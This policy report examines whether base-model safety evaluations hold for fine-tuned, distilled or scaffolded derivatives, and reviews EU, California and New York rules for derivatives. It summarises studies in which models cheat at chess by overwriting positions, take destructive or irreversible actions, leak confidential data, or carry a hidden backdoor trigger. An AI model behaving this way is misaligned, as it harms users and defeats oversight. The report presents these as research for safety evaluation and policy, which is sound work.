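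**Information from the model's provider.** The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, licence and training data, but it need not include the results of dangerous-capability tests. A provider that releases its model under a free and open licence is exempt unless the model has systemic risk. If Kimi K2.5's licence qualifies and its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, as estimated above, Moonshot may not have owed Cursor this documentation.

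Even where the duty applies, companies don't always receive the information. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 and had trouble making sure OpenAI would deliver the required documents. It also describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents. Unique AI adds tools and instructions but doesn't alter the model, and its lawyers concluded that it was usually a distributor, not a provider. The model duties therefore stayed with the developer, while Unique AI ran its own internal assessment. Endal and colleagues advise companies, so they have an interest in making the rules look complicated, but their examples show how uncertain these roles are in practice.

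For many agents, the strongest EU duties will depend on what the agent does, regardless of the compute used to train its model. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit is usually part of a high-risk system. The system's provider must manage its risks, test it, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee it and monitor how it works. A company can also become the provider by putting its name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

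The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Once the duties apply, the instructions for users must include the system's accuracy, robustness and security as measured in testing. A deployer will learn more about the finished agent from these instructions than from a base model's card. However, the technical documentation goes to regulators, and the public will see only limited information in an EU database.

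An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, so these rules wouldn't normally apply to Composer or SWE-2.1. The hospital agent that files insurance claims probably isn't high-risk either, but it would be if the hospital let it help decide which patients get emergency care first.

### Licences, usage policies and contracts

A model's developer can require things by contract that the law doesn't. As a condition of fine-tuning, it could ask a company to repeat certain safety tests, report incidents or give notice before connecting the model to new tools. It can also inspect how the company uses the model and close the company's account. Businesses that buy agents have similar leverage, and certificates such as AIUC-1 exist largely to satisfy them.

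Licences for open-weight models usually require much less. A post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, quotes Kimi K2.5's licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Its only added condition is that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the Kimi name. The condition credits Moonshot and lets the public see which base model a large product uses, but it does not require testing or notice of changes.

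Cursor may have accepted other terms. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot wrote that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The public can't tell whether that agreement covers safety. Contracts in general have this weakness as a substitute for disclosure, because only the parties can read and enforce them. Endal and colleagues also found that contracts between AI suppliers and their customers often leave it unclear who is accountable for what.

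EU law will help a little with high-risk systems by requiring the system's provider and the supplier of a component to agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when the models are free and open. It is hard to see how this will work when the supplier has posted a model's weights online and the provider has downloaded them.

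Contracts work worst for anonymous users of open weights. The developer has no customer to question or account to close, and it can't recall copies that other people have already shared. It could write a testing requirement into the licence, but it would still have to discover a breach, identify the person responsible and prove which base model that person had used. Cursor's link to Kimi came to light because a model name was visible in data from Cursor's service, and someone trying to hide a model's origin would remove the name.

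Restricting access, as Cognition planned for SWE-2 Flash, avoids some of these problems because the developer knows who receives the weights and can make them sign an agreement first. It also gives up much of the benefit of open release, including independent research by people the developer hasn't approved. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its users are who they claim to be, either. Anthropic alleged that distillation campaigns used fraudulent accounts, whose owners had presumably accepted its terms.

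## Do a base model's safety results hold for its derivatives?

A base model's safety results hold only in part for its derivatives. If tests show that the base model lacks a dangerous ability, that will often still be true after light fine-tuning on unrelated material. Results showing that it refuses harmful requests are much less reliable for derivatives, because ordinary fine-tuning and distillation can unintentionally weaken refusals. Under the state laws, most companies that fine-tune a model publish nothing about it, so the base model's report may be the only one a deployer can read.

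Modifying a model can change its capability, its refusals, or its conduct with tools without changing the other two. Capability is what the model can do when it attempts a task. Refusal is whether it declines a harmful request. Conduct with tools is what it does once it can act, including harm that nobody asked for. A single "safety score" often mixes these properties.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

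In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Fine-tuning raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. They suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful works against its caution.

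Fine-tuning for agent tasks can do the same, and it also makes a model better at carrying out the harmful requests it accepts. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on records of harmless web or coding tasks and tested them on harmful tasks before and after this training.

| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
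|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

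After training, the models completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons, but they didn't always refuse fewer. Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks than before, yet completed four times as many. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed about four in five of them, and it had completed only 3% of ordinary web tasks. Its low rate of harm came more from incompetence than from caution, so a report on the base model that gave only this rate would have falsely reassured readers.

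Llama also became somewhat less cautious. Before this training, all its refusals on the web tests began with "I cannot". After training on records in which an agent always proceeds with the task, it was much more likely to begin with an action.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make an agent more likely to do harm that nobody asked for. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use and put it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. The rate rose to 7.3% after training on a public dataset and to 15.5% after training on harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall, and the model never schemed in a separate set of tests. Scores on standard safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts in all the fine-tuned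 versions, so rerunning those benchmarks would not have identified the version most likely to leak. The leak test used a single prompt, and the rates might differ with another.

Other researchers have found much less damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained for only one pass in their main tests, which may explain part of the difference.

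Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful question with a single letter, and that the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Similar errors may account for some of the harm that earlier studies reported, but they cannot explain the harmful tasks that Hahm's agents completed.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

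In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They published the result in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

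Researchers disagree about how far emergent misalignment extends to other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The study compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, which distinguishes emergent misalignment from the ordinary degradation caused by fine-tuning.

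In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, including incorrect financial advice and insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase: Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀), where r₀ is the rate before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate after. If a model deceives in 20% of answers before and 60% after, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The Qwen figure may be low because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of that model's unusual architecture.

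Deception increased in every model, while willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons increased least, by a Δ of at most 0.176. When Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with good answers, almost nothing changed, so the content of the training data mattered more than the act of fine-tuning. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the eight questions Betley's team had used, but it made the models more discriminatory, so a company that reran only those questions would have missed the change.

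*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. For instance, models seemed to recover quickly after a little training on good data, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. This dependence makes the effect harder to predict, which gives little reason to assume that a particular derivative is unaffected.

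### What a student picks up from its teacher

Distillation adds a risk that inspecting the training data may not catch. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student model on the rest. The student often named the same animal when asked for its favourite.

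The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher trained a Qwen student. Cloud and colleagues argue that a trait slightly changes the teacher's weights, which affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate those numbers tends to shift its own weights in the same direction, and so acquires the trait.

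*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. The experiments used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, so the frequency of numbers alone can transmit a preference.

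Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. In their tests it depended on low-rank adaptation, which trains a small added set of weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in 98% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights of a small model, so it does not always require low-rank adaptation.

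In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more worrying than animal preferences between models with the same base. They steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces, and trained a student on its number lists. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, a student learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, though it did so only 23.5% of the time. Training on unrelated text from a teacher also raised accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. No student matched its teacher in any of these experiments.

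Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) provide the closest evidence for commercial agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, had it carry out safe tasks such as listing files, discarded every record that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. With Llama 3.1 8B as both teacher and student, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. When the student could act over several turns, it irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original. A Qwen student with a Llama teacher also became more destructive on average.

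Dixit's results support the same conclusion. Training on records that included harmful steps raised the leak rate to 24.9%. Deleting those steps before training only lowered it to 24.6%, while training on records that were harmless from the start resulted in a rate of 15.5%.

In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a bad habit, so the figures don't estimate how often commercial students go wrong. The experiments do undermine the argument that a student needs no testing if a filter found nothing harmful in its training data. The risk is probably greatest when a lab makes a small model from the weights of its own large one. A student such as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, which has a different base model from its teacher, is less exposed to the subliminal effect, though it can still learn behavior that appears openly in its training text.

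### Why a weaker student can also be less safe

A student may refuse less reliably than its teacher because it learns mainly what its training examples demonstrate. If the examples are 100,000 solved coding problems, none of them shows the teacher declining a request. A developer that keeps only completed tasks discards any refusals. Safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that checks requests on the teacher's servers, don't transfer to the student. The student may therefore contain less information about hacking than its teacher but reveal more of it.

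*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) uses the term "retention assumption" for the mistaken belief that a student model that matches its teacher's main score has also kept everything else that made the teacher reliable.

Several comparisons show that distilled models, or students, don't reliably inherit the safety of their teachers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to teach students to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the students became less safe, and the paper suggests that distillation may have magnified the teacher's small flaws. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that the safety gap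 between teacher and student is not proportional to size or capability, so a developer can't estimate it from the models' general scores.

Small technical choices in distillation can affect safety as much as the choice of teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless data made all three student models comply with more harmful requests than before on most benchmarks. On one benchmark, a Gemma student's compliance rose by 35 percentage points when the training text used the standard chat format and by only 3 when it didn't, a difference no one could have predicted from a report on the base model.

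A student model can also pick up its teacher's attitude to risk. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student that learned tasks from a teacher willing to accept harm to people accepted such risks itself, while a student of a cautious teacher chose the safer option.

Some safety results can improve after distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with the Qwen and Llama models they started from. The distilled models were about 2% less accurate at recognising risky content but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses. Further safety training cut the distilled models' rate of harmful responses to 1.55%, compared with 5.58% for the starting models.

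### The same weights in a different scaffold

Putting a model in an agent scaffold can change its safety results, even without further training. A model that has learned to refuse requests in text doesn't always refuse to carry them out with tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools for tasks such as placing trades, changing grades or retrieving patient records. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe action when tools were available. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model rarely used tools for harmful requests, and every time it did, the action was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so part of the difference between the chat and tool results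 may come from the wording.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A test that checks only the text would have scored these turns as safe.

Instructions in the scaffold also affect an agent's safety, so two companies could deploy the same weights and get very different agents. When Gupta and colleagues added explicit safety reminders to the system prompt, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe actions fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

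Some scaffolds make little difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, both directly and in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the combined score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop seems to come from the change in question format. The third scaffold stripped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, and Gringras found that changing the format alone could move scores by 5 to 20 points. Models also varied widely around the average. On the flattery test, this scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Nobody could have predicted either change from the direct scores. Gringras did not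 test catastrophic risks.

Scaffolds affect capability too. A model that can't find a software flaw from a description may find it once it can run the program, read the error and try again. A negative result in a base model's report therefore applies only to the tools and time the model had in testing.

### Derivatives that keep their safeguards

Developers can avoid much of the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping at the last safe copy kept an average of 93% of the progress on the task. They could not save copies of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance.

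Adding safety examples to the training data also helps, but not always enough. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 such examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

Other methods restore caution after fine-tuning. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable set of added weights. Across five model families, harmful prompts succeeded 32.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it, and 28.4% with the added weights, while accuracy on the task stayed at 90%. Hahm and colleagues searched for short phrases to place at the start of an agent's response. Inserting "I can't" had made Llama refuse every harmful web task but halved its success on ordinary ones. The phrases they found raised refusals substantially and reduced performance by less than 2%.

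Protecting a model in advance seems harder. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models behaved better when their initial training included more examples of well-behaved AI, but the added examples gave them no meaningful resistance to later narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice.

For catastrophic risk, the best reason to rely on a base model's safety report is that the developer ran a worst-case test. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. Such a result covers most later modifications, because few people who download the model have better training methods or more computing power than its developer. The result becomes less reliable as methods and tools improve.

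Many commercial fine-tunes are also too narrow to make a catastrophe more likely. Several thousand insurance claims can teach a model about billing codes but not about pathogens. If the base model can't help an expert build a weapon, the fine-tuned model almost certainly can't either, even if it refuses less often. But if the base model has that ability and only its refusals prevent it from helping, weakening those refusals matters a great deal, even when the training data has nothing to do with weapons.

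### What carries over and what needs new tests

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card stating that its results apply "only to this specific release" and that distilled or fine-tuned versions need new evaluations. The evidence supports requiring new evaluations of refusals and conduct. Requiring them for capability is stricter than necessary, because a company that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style would have to repeat expensive tests on biological weapons.

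| Finding about the base model | After narrow fine-tuning | In a distilled student | In a new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Usually holds if the new data is unrelated to that ability | Usually holds if the student's other training adds nothing relevant | Holds if the original tests used similar tools and computing power |
| It refuses harmful requests | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test that checks actions as well as text |
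| It behaves safely with tools | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test in that scaffold |

A base model's test results put a reliable upper limit on its derivatives' capabilities only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, giving it good tools and letting it make many attempts. If they only asked questions in chat, a later developer may bring out abilities that they missed. The limit also no longer applies after heavy training in a related skill. Cognition's SWE-2.1, for example, became much better at hacking as a by-product of training for general coding ability. A company that trains a coding agent should therefore repeat the cybersecurity tests, even if it can rely on the base report for biology.

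New refusal tests are much cheaper than new capability tests. A company can put the same few hundred harmful requests to the base model and the derivative, in the scaffold it plans to use, and count unsafe actions as well as unsafe answers. If 330 requests produce no failures, the true failure rate on similar requests is probably below about 1% (three divided by the number of requests gives the usual 95% upper limit). Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because automated judges handle incoherent ones badly.

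Such a test works best when the company trusts whoever modified the model. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a hidden trigger. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% when the trigger was present. A company that downloads a derivative from a stranger can't rule out a hidden trigger by asking a standard set of questions or by relying on the original developer's report.

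## What rules for derivatives have been proposed?

Proposed rules would cover derivatives by counting the computing power used for the base model, testing how far a modified model has changed, or placing duties on the companies that own or deploy it. All three approaches have serious weaknesses. Rules based on computing power have become harder to defend since early December, when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fall below the state threshold. California, New York and Congress could each change the rules in 2027, and some federal proposals would override the state laws.

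### Base models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Anthropic clarified that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. That makes it comparable with the state count, which also includes later training.

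Under the definition in AGORA's copy of SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic owes no transparency report on such a model, even if training another model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer. The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that training Fable and Mythos took more than 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models took fewer.

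Few duties can pass to derivatives of a model below the threshold. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and a software company adds 2 × 10^24. Even if the base model's compute counts toward the company's total, that total is only 8.2 × 10^25, so the company has no duties. The lab owes no report on the base model either, though the EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover the lab.

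Labs may still publish safety results for these models voluntarily, as they have for small models, but the state laws would not stop them from shortening or dropping those reports.

In early 2025, after Ethan Mollick published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick's note, quoted in Willison, 2025). Better training methods are a large part of the reason most later models stayed under 10^26 operations. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^26 in about seven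 months, and one that takes 10^26 would take 10^25 in about 15 months.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but a fixed number would soon be out of date again. They could also replace compute with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that labs use loss, among other measurements, to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It would be especially poor for derivatives because it is measured before reinforcement learning. A coding agent could learn to exploit software flaws during that later stage while the base model's recorded loss stayed the same.

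### What a good rule would have to do

California law already includes some criteria for a better rule. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The list on the department's web page also includes input from the open-source community. For derivatives, it also matters whether the rule covers the risky ones and how much it costs small firms.

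| Rule | Catches risky derivatives | Knowable in advance | Outsiders can verify | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count inherited compute | Only if the base model is large; also catches many harmless ones | Only if the base model's compute is public | Rarely | High without an exemption |
| Fraction of original compute | Misses cheap but dangerous changes | Usually, if the original figure is known | Rarely | Low |
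| Distillation clause | Students only | Usually | Hard if the teacher is secret | Depends on the minimum |
| Capability or behaviour test | Best, if the tests are good | Not before testing | Yes, with access to the model | High |
| Duties on the company | All those of large companies, none of small ones | Yes | Usually | None below the threshold |
| Duties on the deployer | Those in the uses it lists | Usually | Often | Can be high |

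If a rule depends on revenue or training budget, a company can tell before training whether the rule will apply, though neither figure shows whether the finished model will help a criminal. Testing can show that, but only once the model exists.

### Rules based on how the model was made

Counting inherited compute would close the fine-tuning loophole that worries Justin Curl, but it would also cover a student who fine-tunes a large open-weight model on a few hundred examples. Legislators could avoid that by exempting small companies or setting a minimum amount of added training. However, a minimum would also exempt modifications that remove safeguards with little training.

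They would also have to deal with secrecy, because a modifier often can't find out how much compute the base model took. Base model developers could help with almost no effort by adding one line to their reports that gives the training compute, or at least whether it passed the threshold. This wouldn't help where the developer publishes no report. Even with perfect information, the rule would miss some important agents at the current threshold, such as Cursor's Composer 2.5, which comes to only about 2 × 10^25 operations even with everything counted.

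A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's compute, like the EU's one-third rule, falls as base models take less compute to train. If a lab can make an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26, the one-third line falls from 10^26 to about 2.7 × 10^25. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, and the rule still imposes no duties on ordinary fine-tuners. But it misses changes that take little compute, such as removing a safeguard. The EU's fallback, a direct finding that systemic risk has changed significantly, lacks much of the certainty that makes the fraction attractive.

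New York's removed clause shows how a distillation rule might work and how quickly its details can become outdated. It exempted distilled models whose final training run cost less than $5 million. If training becomes six times as efficient in a year and prices stay the same, a model that costs $5 million to train this year could be matched next year by one that costs about $830,000 and is exempt. An exemption based on the company's size would last longer.

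A duty to name the teacher model would be hard to verify. The company that trained the student knows which teacher it used, but outsiders may see only the student's answers, and a company that broke the teacher's terms of use has a reason to lie. The duty would still help when developers are honest. Experiments on subliminal learning found that unwanted traits pass most readily between models with the same base, so a tester who knows the teacher has a better idea of what to look for.

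### Testing the derivative itself

A test of what the modified model can and will do measures the danger most directly. It would have caught SWE-2.1, whose score for exploiting software flaws more than doubled after Cognition's own training. It could also catch a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, if it measured refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed one version, behavioural distance, to the European Commission.

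The main objection is that a company would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the law applied to it. California's criteria favour settling that early, so a test after training fits them badly. One reply is to set separate rules for who must test and who must report. A simple criterion, such as whether a company fine-tuned a base model with a known dangerous ability, could trigger a short refusal test, and only a bad result would trigger a full report. Most companies could afford the short test, and few narrow fine-tunes would need the expensive tests on biological weapons.

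Someone also has to judge whether the tests are adequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government provide this assurance at first and gradually hand it to private firms if a healthy market develops. The government would have to approve those firms and keep the power to act if they failed. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They would generally let companies design their own risk management while public bodies check the companies' claims. Applied to derivatives, that approach would favour letting a modifier choose suitable tests, as long as someone outside the company could repeat them.

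### Duties on the company

In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment published a paper on whether AI rules should attach to models or to their uses. Supporters of rules on models say such rules concentrate the burden on developers and leave users free. Supporters of rules on uses say their approach leaves developers free to experiment. The paper finds serious objections to both and argues instead for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI.

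This approach suits derivatives because a covered company must explain how it manages the risks of all its models, whether they came from a new training run, distillation or someone else's weights. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since it requires only large developers to have a framework, but it still ties most duties to frontier models. If the duties covered everything a large AI company released, SpaceX would have to account for Composer 2.5, even though the model is far below 10^26 operations, and Anthropic would have to report on the Claude models that, according to Kaplan's disclosure, fall outside the law.

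Revenue alone would be a bad way to choose which companies to cover, because about 9,100 American companies exceed $500 million and most of them develop no AI. Annual spending on AI development would work better but is harder to check from public accounts. A more serious objection to either measure is that a small company can release a dangerous derivative. Supporters can reply that the leading companies make the strongest models, so checking those companies thoroughly addresses most of the danger. That reply is less convincing for open-weight models, which give small companies a very strong starting point.

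Another version places the duty on the developer of the base model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung accept that companies that modify models can undermine rules that bind only the original developer, by adding capabilities or weakening safeguards. But regulating these companies directly is difficult because they are numerous, varied and growing in number, and it could stifle innovation. Williams et al. expect that original developers will have to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They would consider direct duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

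That order makes sense where the lab hosts the model, because it can inspect fine-tuning jobs and refuse some. SB 1047 went much further by requiring the original developer to guard against harm from derivatives. CSIS calls the bill's shutdown duty, which extended to modified copies, one of its most controversial provisions. It notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this duty.

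### Duties on whoever deploys the agent

The deployer chooses an agent's tools, permissions and instructions, which can change its behavior without further training. Of the six rules, only the one for deployers naturally applies to the hospital group in the opening example. It also suits everyday harms such as false insurance claims, which are far too small to meet the state definition of catastrophic risk.

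The Carnegie paper of 2025 warns that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. If one software company sells a fine-tuned model to 1,000 hospitals, a duty on the model requires one assessment, while a duty on each deployer could require 1,000. Most hospitals know less about language models than the company that trained theirs. A rule could reduce duplication by letting deployers rely on the modifier's tests of the model and check only what they changed themselves, such as the agent's access to payments or patient records. That would work only if the modifier had to share its test results, which the state laws do not usually require.

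According to CSIS, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that provide computing power. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while more modest ones, closer to what companies already do, have become law. John Bailey, in a report for AEI, also prefers to start with transparency while the technology is changing quickly. On that evidence, a short disclosure duty for modifiers has a better chance of passing than mandatory audits of every derivative. The duty might require a company to name its base model, describe the added training in general terms and say which safety tests it repeated. A buyer could then see whether the modified model had been tested, although the disclosure wouldn't prove that the agent was safe.

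### The defence of open-weight models

Any of these rules could affect people who release or modify open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models that the Trump administration was considering. Masnick (2026) reports in Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed it some days late and that Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Masnick believes that restricting these models would do the wider AI ecosystem more harm than good, and he accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while seeking to forbid what makes open models useful.

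The argument is strongest against duties on the original developer. A lab that has published its weights can't see who modifies them or stop a particular change, so a law that made it answerable for every derivative might lead it to keep the weights private. Supporters of such duties can reply that, before release, the lab can still fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. A duty to test once before release and act on the result is much easier to defend than open-ended responsibility for what other people do with the weights.

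The letter's objections to banning or limiting open models apply less to a disclosure rule for modifiers, because requiring a company to say which model it built on is neither a ban nor a limit. Both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models.

### What California and New York can change

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The department could propose a lower compute threshold or a capability test, and could clarify whether the base model's compute counts towards the total for a developer that modifies it. Since the department must consider widely accepted international standards, it could also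 borrow from the EU's rules for such developers.

The department's instructions favour developers "themselves at the frontier", so it is unlikely to recommend covering every company that fine-tunes a large model. Kaplan's disclosure gives it a much better reason to revisit the first definition, because the law is meant to apply to frontier models, and some of them now seem to fall below 10^26 operations.

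The legislature would have to pass a new bill to turn recommendations into law, and several are already before it. The Governor of California promised "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement of 18 November. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, lawmakers introduced a group of AI bills that includes measures on independent oversight of frontier developers.

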